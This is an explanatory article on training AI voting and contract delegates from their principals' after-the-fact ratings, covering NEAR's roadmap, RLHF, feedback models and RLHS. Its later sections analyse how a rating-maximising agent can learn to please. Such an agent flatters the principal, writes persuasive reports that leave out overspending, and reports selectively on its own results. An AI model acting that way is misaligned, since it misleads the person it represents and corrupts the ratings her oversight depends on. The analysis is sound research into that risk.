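# Post-decision feedback as a training signal for AI delegates

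## What post-decision feedback is and where it comes from

Post-decision feedback is a person's rating of, or correction to, a decision that an AI agent has already made for them. Imagine a woman who belongs to an online organisation whose members pay for software projects out of a common fund. A team asks the fund to pay for a year of programming workshops. She has no time to read the budget, so her AI agent reads it and votes in favour. The next day she reads the vote and its two-line explanation, gives the vote two stars out of five, and adds that she would rather pay for software than for events. The agent's software uses the rating to correct its estimate of what she wants, which guides its next vote.

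She is the principal, the person for whom the agent decides. The agent is her delegate agent because it acts without asking for her approval each time. Its preference model is whatever it uses to predict her wishes, which could be a page of notes about her, a statistical model, or the trained weights of a neural network.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), a book excerpt on AI and democracy, describes a similar loop for citizens. A proxy guesses how a voter would answer a new policy question, checks the guess with the voter, and takes the correction. The corrections teach the proxy how often it needs to consult the voter and show the voter how far to rely on the proxy. But the questions may be hypothetical, so a wrong guess may have no consequences, whereas post-decision feedback in the strict sense comes after the vote has counted.

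### The NEAR roadmap

NEAR is a blockchain network whose token holders vote on its economic rules and treasury through a body called House of Stake. The NEAR Foundation's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap*, an undated plan whose forecast begins in the last quarter of 2025, includes an item called "Post-proposal RLHF". RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train chatbots. Under the plan, stakeholders would rate their delegated agent's alignment after every proposal, and the ratings would improve the agent's "preference mapping".

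The foundation divides its plan into three overlapping phases. In the first, "support", assistants summarise and explain proposals while people still make the decisions. In "represent", agents act as people's proxies. In "organise", agents make their own decisions and coordinate the humans. Post-proposal RLHF is part of the represent phase, along with tools that would let stakeholders widen or narrow an agent's authority issue by issue and audit its reasoning. The plan for this phase also sketches where the preference model would come from. Software would sort the community's opinions into clusters and build a stock persona for each. A stakeholder would then choose a persona and adapt it into a "digital twin" with a private memory. Ratings would correct the agent as it voted.

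The foundation wants to track how well it can read stakeholders' preferences ("legibility"), how faithfully agents follow them ("alignment") and how much agents may do alone ("autonomy"). Its rule for trusting agents, which links the phases, is that autonomy can safely grow as legibility and alignment improve. It leaves the question of how to measure alignment to later research.

Readers complained that the draft tried to do too much, and the final version, the NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, dropped the RLHF label. Its first delegate agent would vote based on automatic evaluations of whether each proposal is clear and complete, follows the template, and fits NEAR's mission. None of these criteria is about any particular member. The *AI Governance Product Roadmap* includes rating the agent's votes only as a possible later upgrade, to help the agent represent "its constituents"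 better.

The change to the plural matters more than the loss of the label. In the draft, each stakeholder rates their own agent, whereas in the final version many people rate a shared one unless they copy and personalise it. Pooled ratings describe the average constituent, so a member with unusual preferences could be outvoted by the others who rate the same delegate. Both documents are plans, not evidence that the loop works, and House of Stake's programme for April to December 2026 does not mention an AI delegate.

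### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the score from human judgements instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the program controlling the robot or playing the game was trained on scores from that network. About an hour of human judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

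Developers of language models later adopted the procedure. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one part of a longer training sequence that now follows a model's initial training on text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) details how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which illustrates the standard pipeline. The team started with a language model that already followed instructions tolerably well, because it had been trained on answers written by people, and then took three steps.

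1. **Collect comparisons.** The team hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt a contractor saw between four and nine answers and ranked them. There were about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the set held somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.
2. **Fit a reward model.** A second network reads a prompt and an answer and gives out one number, r. Training adjusts the network until its numbers reproduce the rankings as well as they can, on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
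3. **Train against it.** The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. No human rates anything at this step. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the training from exploiting the reward model's mistakes too freely.

The formula in the second step is a rating model, an assumption about how people's preferences produce the judgements they give. Christiano and colleagues used the same formula but allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random. A delegate also needs a rating model, and a wrong one will lead it to misinterpret a two-star rating.

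The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time when both models were at full size.

### What changes when the rater is the principal

| | RLHF, as in InstructGPT | Post-decision feedback to a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | About 40 paid contractors, pooled | One principal |
| What the rater sees | Several answers to the same prompt | One decision, already taken |
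| Number of judgements | At least 200,000 pairs | One per decision |
| Effect of a bad output | None outside the training run | Money spent, or a deal signed |
| Whose wishes count | Those of an absent user, which the rater has to guess | The rater's own |

The best argument for the method is that the principal rates her own delegate, so no one else has to guess what she wanted. Ouyang and colleagues relied on contractors, and they concede that the contractors did not write the prompts and so could misread what a user intended. They also say that the model learned the preferences of the contractors, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers who happened to send prompts.

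The person who delegated the vote knows her own wishes better than any of OpenAI's contractors could, but she knows the case she is judging less well than they knew theirs. The contractors passed a screening test, worked from detailed instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a chat room. She delegated the vote because she had no time to study the proposal, and what she knows about it may come mostly from the agent's two-line explanation.

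Pooling also means something different in the two settings. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test the team trained reward models on four-fifths of the contractors and checked them on the rest; the models predicted the choices of people they had never learned from 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the people in the training set. For a chatbot that serves everyone, those are good figures. But a pooled model still misses about three choices in ten, and although some of the misses must be plain inconsistency on the raters' part, the rest is what makes one person differ from another. A personal delegate exists to capture that remainder. (The figures concern answers to chatbot prompts, and nothing in them fixes how much people's votes would differ.)

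Ratings are also scarce. The Block's *NEAR governance approves proposal to cut token issuance ceiling to 1.6%* (2026) reports on an early November 2026 vote on proposal HSP-029. If the proposals are numbered in order, a member of House of Stake could have rated at most 29 votes by then. House of Stake counted 425 addresses that had locked tokens by 23 March 2026, of which 139 had delegated to another address. If all 139 had used an AI delegate and rated all 29 votes, the whole network would have produced about 4,000 ratings. Even for simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task. A delegate built on a language model starts with a lot of general knowledge about people, which may help it learn more from each correction, but the RLHF results cannot show how much more.

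Each of those ratings also carries less information than a comparison. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and a comparison holds the situation fixed while the rater weighs two results. A two-star rating of a single vote could mean that the agent chose wrongly, that it explained itself badly, or that the rater seldom gives more than three stars. If the vote was yes-or-no, the rater at least knows what the alternative was. If the agent has negotiated a contract, a low rating doesn't show which of the many other possible contracts she would have preferred.

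Real consequences limit what a delegate can try. During RLHF, a chatbot can give a poor answer, receive a low score and move on, but a delegate's experiments can harm its principal. The delegate also cannot vote both ways to find out which vote earns more stars. The rating may arrive after the workshops have succeeded or failed, in which case it partly reflects luck.

Voting also differs from the kind of task RLHF was invented for. Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. For example, hardly anyone could steer a robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed. A principal can demonstrate a vote with one click, but recognising a good vote takes the study she hoped to avoid. She can therefore give her delegate information the robot never had, by occasionally deciding a case herself before she sees what the agent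 chose.

Calling a delegate's training RLHF does not establish that it uses reinforcement learning, because people use the term loosely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes direct preference methods in its chapter on RLHF, and Lambert's *RLHF Book*, the online edition of his textbook, describes these methods as working "without an explicit reward model or RL loop". The NEAR Foundation's draft refers only to feedback loops, and the tools it lists for personalising an agent range from private memory and document retrieval to fine-tuning the model. A two-star rating might therefore end up as one line in a text file, "prefers software to events", which the agent reads before the next vote. The principal could inspect and delete that line, which she could not do with a change to a network's weights.

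### What the delegate should match

A correction requires a standard for what the decision should have been. A delegate could try to follow what its principal has said, what she has chosen before, or what she would choose if she knew the case, and these differ more often than one might expect.

Stated wishes are the simplest target. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) cites the UOMI Network, where agents vote on behalf of token holders according to rules fixed in advance. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body that runs its votes and funds through blockchain software.) Anyone can check whether an agent obeyed a rule, but rules go out of date. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a paper on democracy in such organisations, warns that a principal who trusts the agent too much may stop noticing that conditions have changed, and then fail to revise her preferences or pass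 the revision on.

An agent can learn from a principal's past choices without anyone having to write rules. According to AI Frontiers, a proxy need not consult the voter at all when her voting history and earlier conversations clearly indicate a position. Researchers can also easily score the agent by its agreement rate, the share of decisions on which it chose what the principal independently chose. But an agent that faithfully copies a record of past votes will also copy the hasty ones.

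The informed choice is what the principal would decide if she had studied the matter herself. It is the most attractive target and the hardest to determine. The AI Frontiers excerpt contains the serious objection that education, discussion and debate create political preferences, rather than those preferences existing beforehand for a machine to find. If that is right, there may be no informed choice until the principal has learned about the matter, and the result could depend on whom she listened to. The objection seems strongest for large political questions and weaker for a workshop budget, where the principal's values are fairly settled and she lacks only the facts. In such cases, one can approximate the informed choice by having principals study a sample of proposals properly and then vote.

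Predicting the group's decision is different from all of these, though a high score on it can look like representation. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI voter on 3,382 proposals and found that its simulated votes matched the final outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. If both figures cover the same ballots, the AI must have differed from the average voter on at least 15.9% of them. Because it usually sided with the majority, it would have been of little use to a member who often votes with the minority.

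Representing means deciding as the principal would if she had studied the matter herself. Pleasing means getting higher ratings from her without bringing the decisions closer to what she would have chosen. In chatbots, this is usually called sycophancy. Neither term implies a motive, since a system that shifts towards whatever earned high ratings can end up pleasing people without intending to.

The workshop vote shows how the principal's satisfaction can diverge from how well the agent represents her. Suppose page nine of the budget allots most of the money to software that the trainees will build and maintain, which is the kind of thing she likes to fund. Had she read that page, she would have voted yes. The agent read it and voted yes, so it represented her, but she gave it two stars because the word "workshops" put her off. When a similar proposal comes up, the corrected agent votes no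 and receives five stars. She is more satisfied, although the agent now represents her less well. The agent could also have kept voting yes and added compliments on her judgement to its explanations, which might have raised its ratings without changing any votes.

Ouyang and colleagues noticed a milder problem in InstructGPT. The model sometimes hedged at length over simple questions. They suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility, which led contractors to favour hedged answers and the reward model to learn this preference. They could see the fault because they read the answers as well as the scores, and they ran separate tests of truthfulness, on which the model did improve. A delegate's principal usually has only her own ratings to go by. If NEAR or anyone else used those ratings to measure alignment and decide which agents get more autonomy, the agent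 that learned to vote no on workshops would get it first.

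## How a rating changes the agent's model of a person

The agent in the workshop example turned against workshops because its software read two stars as a dislike of training events. That reading takes place at one step of a cycle, which any delegate that learns from ratings has to repeat:

1. The agent reads the case and uses its preference model to predict what the principal would want.
2. It decides, and the vote counts or the deal binds her.
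3. It reports the decision to her, usually with a short explanation.
4. She rates the decision, corrects it, or ignores the report.
5. The software turns her response into a change in the preference model.
6. The next case comes up, and the agent decides it with the changed model.

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built a cycle of this kind for household and shopping tasks in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, with language models playing the users. Their agent keeps short notes on each user. When told to bring a user's favourite drink, it searches the notes, asks a question if it finds nothing relevant, and fetches something. If the drink is wrong, the user objects, "Actually, I like Sprite most now." A language model then checks whether the objection contains anything worth keeping. If it does, the model shortens it to a note and either rewrites the most similar old note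 or adds a new one.

Step five is easy here because the user explains what was wrong. A star rating comes without an explanation, so the software has to interpret it. It can treat the rating as evidence about what the principal wants or as a score to raise.

### Ratings as evidence

Suppose a principal either favours grants or favours thrift, and the agent considers the two equally likely. It votes for a grant. A grant-favourer would approve of that vote with probability 0.8. A thrift-favourer would approve with probability 0.3, perhaps because this grant looked like unusually good value. These two numbers are the agent's rating model. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

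P(type | rating) = P(rating | type) × P(type) / P(rating)

If she approves, the joint probabilities are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for favouring grants and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for favouring thrift, so the agent raises its probability that she favours grants from 0.50 to 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73. If she disapproves, the joint probabilities are 0.10 and 0.35, and the agent lowers that probability from 0.50 to 0.10 / 0.45, or about 0.22. Disapproval changes the probability slightly more because someone who favours thrift is 3.5 times as likely to disapprove as someone who favours grants, while someone who favours grants is only about 2.7 times as likely to approve as someone who favours thrift.

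One rating raises the agent's chance of matching her on the next such case from 50% to 75%, if the agent votes for whatever the more probable type would want. But if a disapproval follows an approval, most of the gain is lost, and the belief ends at 0.43, close to where it began.

The agent still has to turn the belief into a decision. If it uses ratings only as evidence, it picks the decision a with the highest value of

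Σ P(type | ratings so far) × U(a, type)

where U(a, type) is how good the decision would be for a principal of that type, and the sum runs over the types. Researchers call this kind of arrangement an assistance game. A person and a machine share one goal, but only the person knows what it is, and the machine has to work it out from what she does. Ratings affect the belief and nothing else in the formula, so the agent gains nothing from five stars as such. If its rating model allows for flattery, a high rating that follows a compliment will count for less. The agent also has a reason to ask her before deciding, whenever a mistake would cost more than the interruption.

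All of this depends on a correct rating model. Suppose the principal favours thrift but, out of politeness, approves of 60% of grant votes instead of the 30% the agent assumes. Each approval multiplies the agent's odds that she favours grants by 8/3, and each disapproval multiplies them by 2/7. At those rates, the agent will eventually conclude that anyone who approves of more than about 56% of grant votes favours grants. More ratings from this principal would therefore, in the long run, make the agent more confident in the false belief that she favours grants.

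### Ratings as a reward

The alternative is to maximise the rating itself. With the same belief, the agent picks the decision with the highest value of

Σ P(type | ratings so far) × E[rating | a, type]

Under the reward rule, the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected rating. Under the evidence rule, it uses ratings to learn what the person favours and chooses the decision with the highest expected value. The two rules often agree, but they can differ when some decisions earn approval more easily than others. Suppose a person who favours thrift approves of votes against grants with probability 0.9, and even a person who favours grants approves of them with probability 0.4. Suppose also that the agent is 55% sure that the person it votes for favours grants, and that a wrong vote would be equally bad in either direction. Under the evidence rule, it votes for the grant. Under the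 reward rule, it votes against, because the expected approval is 0.625 for voting against and 0.575 for voting in favour. It would have to be more than 60% sure that she favours grants before it voted for one.

Many reinforcement learning systems hold no explicit belief about the person at all. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, use an update that amounts to

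change in weights = step size × feedback × gradient of log π(decision)

where π(decision) is the probability that the agent would make that decision, and the gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the decision more likely next time, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Take the simplest case, a system with one weight, a step size of 1 and an even chance of voting either way. An approval scored as +1 would raise the chance of voting for the next grant from 0.50 to 0.62, and a disapproval scored as −1 would lower it to 0.38. The two steps are the same size because nothing in the rule represents how readily different people approve.

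RLHF on chatbots combines the two uses. Developers fit a reward model to human judgements as evidence, then train the chatbot to maximise the reward model's scores.

Experiments on how people teach support the evidence reading. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a virtual animal-training task in which the two readings predict different feedback. In both experiments, people's rewards fitted a model of feedback as a comment on the action better than a model in which the learner simply maximises reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a later article on the same question, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. People seem to treat feedback similarly when they interpret it. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues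 (2021) found that people interpret a punishment as a message, and expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

A learner that maximises a trainer's feedback can go badly wrong. If a trainer praises a dog for every step towards a door, the dog may earn more praise by walking away and coming back than by going through. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such "positive reward cycles" led to unintended behaviour. Training a virtual animal is very different from rating a vote on a treasury, but a principal who gives two stars presumably also means to tell her agent something.

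### What a lone rating leaves open

Even an agent that treats ratings as evidence has to work out how strict the rater is. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, simulate agents that vote for absent members of a group. They assume that each voter weighs up features of an option, such as its cost and feasibility, and approves it if the weighted total clears a personal threshold. People are inconsistent, so the delegates learn from a probability:

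P(approve) = σ(w · x − τ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the list of the option's features, w is the voter's weights on those features, and τ is her threshold. A single disapproval could mean that her weights count against the option or that her threshold is high. The delegate separates the two by fitting both to a long record of her ratings of options with different features.

In the simulations, 20 voters chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Outcomes stayed about equally fair until voters missed more than half the rounds, and worsened when they hardly ever voted, because the delegates then had too little to learn from. The people who most need a delegate would therefore supply the least data. The test also favored the method, because the simulated voters decided in much the way the delegates assumed.

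The delegates learned from the voters' own approvals, not from ratings of the delegates' decisions. A voter who approves two of five options has also passed over the other three, but a rating covers only the option the agent chose. A low rating therefore doesn't show that another option was better, and the agent should sign a two-star contract again if every other contract on offer was worse.

A run of approved decisions does not prove that an agent shares a person's preferences. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) study an agent that picks its favourite option from a list but may misread the list. They show that all its recommendations can agree with a person's preferences even when its own ranking differs from hers. In one example with options x, y and z, the recommendations establish only that the agent ranks x above y, so z could come anywhere in its ranking. If the agent later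 learned to read the lists correctly, the person might discover that it had preferred z all along.

The agent also has to work out which feature the principal was rating. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an agent learns that a user named Kate likes Coke, brings her one when she is sleepy, and finds out that she prefers tea at such times. Its original note was true but too broad. In their shopping test, a product could fail because of a single bad feature, and the simulated user then named that feature. Without such a comment, an agent would need to see the user's reactions to many cases that differ in one respect at a time, but a delegate can't choose which proposals come up.

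### Comparisons, thumbs and edits

Pairwise comparisons remove the problem of strictness. InstructGPT's reward model is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between the two scores matters. If a strict rater marks everything down by two points, both scores fall and the difference stays the same. A comparison also covers the option not taken, but it doesn't show whether either option was good, since the better of two bad contracts would still be preferred.

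Comparisons are hard to get. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues point out in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that they rarely occur in practice, because an agent normally produces one output and the user reacts to it. For a yes-or-no vote, asking the principal which decision she prefers amounts to asking her to vote. A negotiating agent, though, could show her the best rejected draft next to the one it signed.

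KTO, a training method that Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only a label of good or bad for each output. It is named after Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each output gets a score r, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model. Training adjusts the model to increase σ(β(r − z)) for outputs labelled good and σ(β(z − r)) for outputs labelled bad. The reference point z measures how far the model has drifted from the starting model on average, and β controls how sharply the value changes around z.

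A thumbs-up on a vote is the kind of label that Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can train on. But KTO takes its reference point from the model, not the rater, so a strict principal's thumbs-down counts as much as a lenient one's. Differences in strictness may partly cancel out across thousands of users, but a delegate that learns from one principal has no other ratings to offset hers.

Edits carry much more information than ratings. In PRELUDE, the framework that Gao and colleagues propose, a user asks an agent for a piece of writing and revises the draft before using it. The penalty for that round is the edit distance between the draft and her revision, which measures how much she had to change. To keep the total penalty low over all rounds, the agent infers a description of her preference from past edits and writes the next draft to match. In one example, the user turns a paragraph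 about farming into clipped bullet points, from which an agent could reasonably infer that she wants bullet points next time.

A principal could correct a contract in the same way. If she strikes out "delivery within 90 days" and writes "30", she shows which feature she wants changed, in which direction and by how much. The clauses she left alone are harder to interpret, because she may have liked them or never read them. Gao and colleagues warn that an edit does not directly state the preference behind it and can be interpreted in several ways. People who use a writing assistant also have a motive to edit that a principal lacks, because they are about to send the text, while her corrections cannot change a contract that is already signed.

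### Ratings depend on what the agent usually does

A principal's standards may also shift as she gets used to her agent. An early system called TAMER did not account for this. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had ordinary users train agents with rewards and punishments. TAMER learns to predict how much reward the trainer would give for each action and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), TAMER assumes that feedback depends only on the quality of the action and not on how the agent has been behaving.

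MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption by having online participants train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and watched it perform at that level for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round earned an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good, so the same step was rated positively or negatively depending on the dog's earlier performance. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 in every group, so the effect is clear for groups but would be hard to detect in one person's rating.

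COACH, the learning algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from the start. As a good action becomes the agent's usual behaviour, its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), shrinks to zero. Praise should therefore fade as the agent improves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which builds on COACH, describes how trainers gradually stop rewarding good behaviour that has become routine.

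An agent can unlearn a correct behavior if it treats a decline in praise as evidence that the behavior is worth less. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot promptly moved forward because one reward was much less than TAMER had predicted for staying, which lowered the estimate for staying below the estimate for moving.

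A delegate's principal might give five stars to its first well-judged grant vote but only three after a year of such votes, because she has come to take them for granted. If the software records the lower rating as a fall in value, the agent may abandon a policy she still values.

COACH does not fully solve the problem. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that it can perform suboptimally under three types of feedback, including the advantage feedback its inventors designed it for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three. COACH also learned under conditions that no delegate will have. Its robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds and learned each behaviour in less than two minutes, enough time for up to about 3,600 decisions.

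Liang and colleagues' agent, a much more recent design, avoids the problem of fading praise because it learns from verbal corrections and expects none when it has acted well. If the user says nothing, it leaves its notes unchanged. This creates a different ambiguity for a delegate, because a silent principal may agree with the vote or may never have opened the report.

### Where the agent keeps what it learned

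| Where the update goes | How a rating changes it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A text profile in the agent's prompt | A language model adds or rewrites a line | The line may be too broad, and the agent may apply it unevenly |
| A separate preference model | Software recalculates probabilities or feature weights | Someone must choose the features and describe every case in terms of them |
| The language model's own weights | Further training shifts them | It takes the most data and computing, and the principal cannot read or delete the result |

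Agents that keep a text profile of a person can learn quickly. Liang and colleagues let their agents learn the tastes of simulated users, changed the tastes, let the agents learn again, and then tested them without any feedback. In the shopping task, an agent that could both ask questions beforehand and receive corrections afterwards chose correctly in 70.3% of cases, compared with 66.9% with corrections alone, 56.0% with questions alone, and 27.0% without any memory. In the household task, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory (35.7% against 44.8%). It had stopped asking because its notes, though out of date, seemed to answer every question.

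Feedback after the decision can expose mistakes that the agent has no reason to suspect, which is a strong argument for it. Liang and colleagues also make this argument mathematically. Suppose a person's tastes change K times, each correction reveals the right action, and the cases are otherwise unambiguous. An agent that updates after its first error following each change then makes at most about K errors. Without such corrections, its errors grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

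Noisy ratings weaken the guarantee considerably. Suppose the earlier principal, who favours either grants or thrift, has approved of five grant votes in a row. The agent's odds that she favours grants are now about 135 to 1. If she then turns thrifty, it takes four straight disapprovals to bring the odds below even. Someone who favours thrift still approves of 30% of grant votes, so the odds take more than eight votes on average to fall that far. A rating model that gave less weight to old ratings would adapt sooner, but its estimates would be less certain for a principal whose views had stayed the same. Liang and colleagues' simulated users, by contrast, gave corrections that followed their assigned tastes and came straight after the mistake.

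Fully fine-tuning a model on one person's ratings requires more data than most people have. In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) instead propose training a small model to guide a large one. The large model drafts a text without knowing anything about the writer, compares the draft with what the writer wrote, and states the differences as rules. The small model learns to produce such rules for new tasks, and the large model follows them. Human judges preferred the results to those of a small model trained directly on the person's texts 92.2% of the time, and to those of a large model with a few samples of the person's writing in its prompt 73.4% of the time.

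These tests concerned the style of emails, articles and product reviews. The datasets were small for machine learning, but the email collection averaged about 210 messages per sender and the review collection had 1,500 per person, whereas a House of Stake member could have rated at most 29 votes. With so few ratings, training a personal set of weights looks unpromising, and a text profile or a preference model with very few parameters is more realistic.

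### Borrowing from other principals

A delegate with few ratings of its own can partly compensate by learning from other people's. In personalised RLHF, developers train one reward model on everyone's judgements but let part of it vary by person, for example through a short list of numbers that represents each user. The shared part learns what most people want from a grant proposal, so the delegate needs an individual's ratings only to learn how she differs. The stock personas in the NEAR Foundation's draft would serve a similar purpose, using a cluster of like-minded members instead of the whole population.

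Statisticians have a simple formula for this kind of borrowing:

estimate = (n × her own average + k × the group's average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of ratings she has given. The constant k is large if one person's ratings are noisy and small if people differ greatly. With k = 10, the estimate is one-third hers and two-thirds the group's after five ratings. It is nine-tenths hers after 90 ratings, though she may never give that many if there are only a few votes a year.

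Starting from what most members prefer works well for a typical member, but it can be worse than starting from ignorance for an unusual one. Suppose 90% of members favour thrift and the agent begins with that figure instead of even odds. It will be right about nine members in ten before they have rated anything. But when the tenth approves of a vote for a grant, the probability that she favours grants rises only from 0.10 to 0.23, and the agent continues to vote against grants. Liang and colleagues also object that existing personalised RLHF methods typically need a lot of data from each user in advance and train only once, which makes them poorly suited to new users and to changing tastes.

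Language models may pull people towards the average even without a pooled reward model. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages that a person already followed, using 50 pairs for each of 1,000 people. When the model had no information about the person, the pages it chose were 0.21 standard deviations more popular than random picks from the same pairs. Giving it a profile with the person's age, gender, ten other pages and a summary of their posts reduced the difference to 0.08.

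In a second study, 348 people picked films, books or podcasts from a catalogue. An agent without a profile again made more mainstream choices than the people themselves, by 2.2 standard deviations. An agent with a profile overcorrected, making choices 0.74 standard deviations less mainstream than theirs. A profile may lead an agent to exaggerate whatever is distinctive about a person. Neither study involved ratings or votes, so neither shows how strongly a pooled reward model would distort a delegate's decisions.

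Both studies found that the personalised agent chose from a narrower range of topics than people did themselves. Matz and colleagues attribute this to agents repeatedly picking the likeliest option. The same thing could happen to a voter. If she backs software over events in seven cases out of ten, and the agent cannot predict which seven, its safest guess is software every time. It will then disagree with her in three cases out of ten, and it will never receive a rating for a vote in favour of an event. She would have to supply that information some other way, for instance by casting an occasional blind vote.

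## Why learning from ratings can teach an agent to please

So far the principal has read a neutral description of each vote. But the delegate writes that description, and the wording affects the rating. Suppose the agent in the grants-or-thrift example casts the same votes but starts writing more persuasive reports, which praise the applicants and leave out last year's overspending. Approval of grant votes then rises from 80% to 90% among principals who favour grants, and from 30% to 80% among those who favour thrift.

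An approval is now very weak evidence that the principal favours grants. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule puts the probability at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 0.53, after one approval. An agent that still uses its old rating model puts it at 0.73. After five approvals in a row, the agent's figure is 0.99, and the correct one is 0.64. A principal who favours thrift had about one chance in 400 of approving five times in a row when reports were plain, but has about one in three when they are persuasive. More ratings don't help, because she approves of 80% of grant votes, and the old rating model eventually concludes that a principal favours grants if she approves of more than 56%.

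An agent that maximises ratings will adopt the persuasive style if it finds it. When a principal is equally likely to favour grants or thrift, a vote for a grant gets an expected approval of 0.55 with a plain report and 0.85 with a persuasive one. Voting against the grant and reporting plainly raises approval only to 0.65. An agent that knew what each principal wanted, voted accordingly and reported plainly would also average 0.85, with 0.8 from principals who favour grants and 0.9 from those who favour thrift. A delegate that knows nothing about its principals but writes persuasively can therefore get the same average rating as one that always votes as they want and reports plainly.

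These numbers are invented. How general the problem is depends on formal arguments, which make different assumptions about what the agent can influence.

### Ratings that rest on a prediction

A principal who rates a grant vote the next day cannot know whether the project will deliver. She has to predict it, and most of what she knows comes from the agent. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, build their argument on this dependence. (They are a different team from the one behind the household and shopping agent.) In their model a person talks to an AI system, then acts, and then lives with the results. They define two ways of valuing the conversation:

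foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over states s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over states s drawn from P(s | w)

Here s is the state of the world, z is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) is the utility she can expect, given her preferences, if the world is in state s and she acts on z. Foresight value and hindsight value differ only in where the states come from. Foresight value takes them from b, her own belief about the world, while hindsight value takes them from P, the prediction of a separate model of the world, whose information w excludes anything the AI system told her.

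Her state of mind appears twice in the foresight formula, in EU and in b. It belongs in EU, because good advice should get credit for helping her act well. Its presence in b is a problem, because an agent can raise the foresight value by raising her hopes, even if nothing in the world has improved.

Suppose a grant is worth +1 to her if the project delivers and −1 if it fails, and a vote against it is worth 0. The agent has read the accounts and puts the chance of delivery at 40%, so a vote in favour is worth −0.2. If an overly optimistic report convinces her that the chance is 80%, the foresight value of the same vote is 0.6. An agent that maximises immediate ratings will write that report and vote for the grant, so the opportunity to persuade her changes its decision as well as its rating. An agent that maximises hindsight value will vote against the grant, because the report doesn't change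 the hindsight value of −0.2.

As a remedy, Liang, Hu and colleagues propose showing people an outcome before they rate. The outcome can be simulated, as in their training method, RLHS, and the simulation may even be inaccurate, as long as the outcome does not depend on what the agent said. The agent then has nothing to gain from distorting raters' expectations, because those expectations no longer determine the rating. When a language model simulates the outcome, developers can keep it independent of what the agent said by leaving the conversation out of the model's prompt.

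A delegate that reports on its own decisions may not meet this condition. The condition holds for any result the principal can look up in a record the agent doesn't control, such as published software or a blockchain payment. If she instead asks her delegate how the workshops went, the agent that made the forecast also reports the result, and it could choose which outcomes to mention. Votes against a proposal add another difficulty, because a rejected project has no outcome for her to see.

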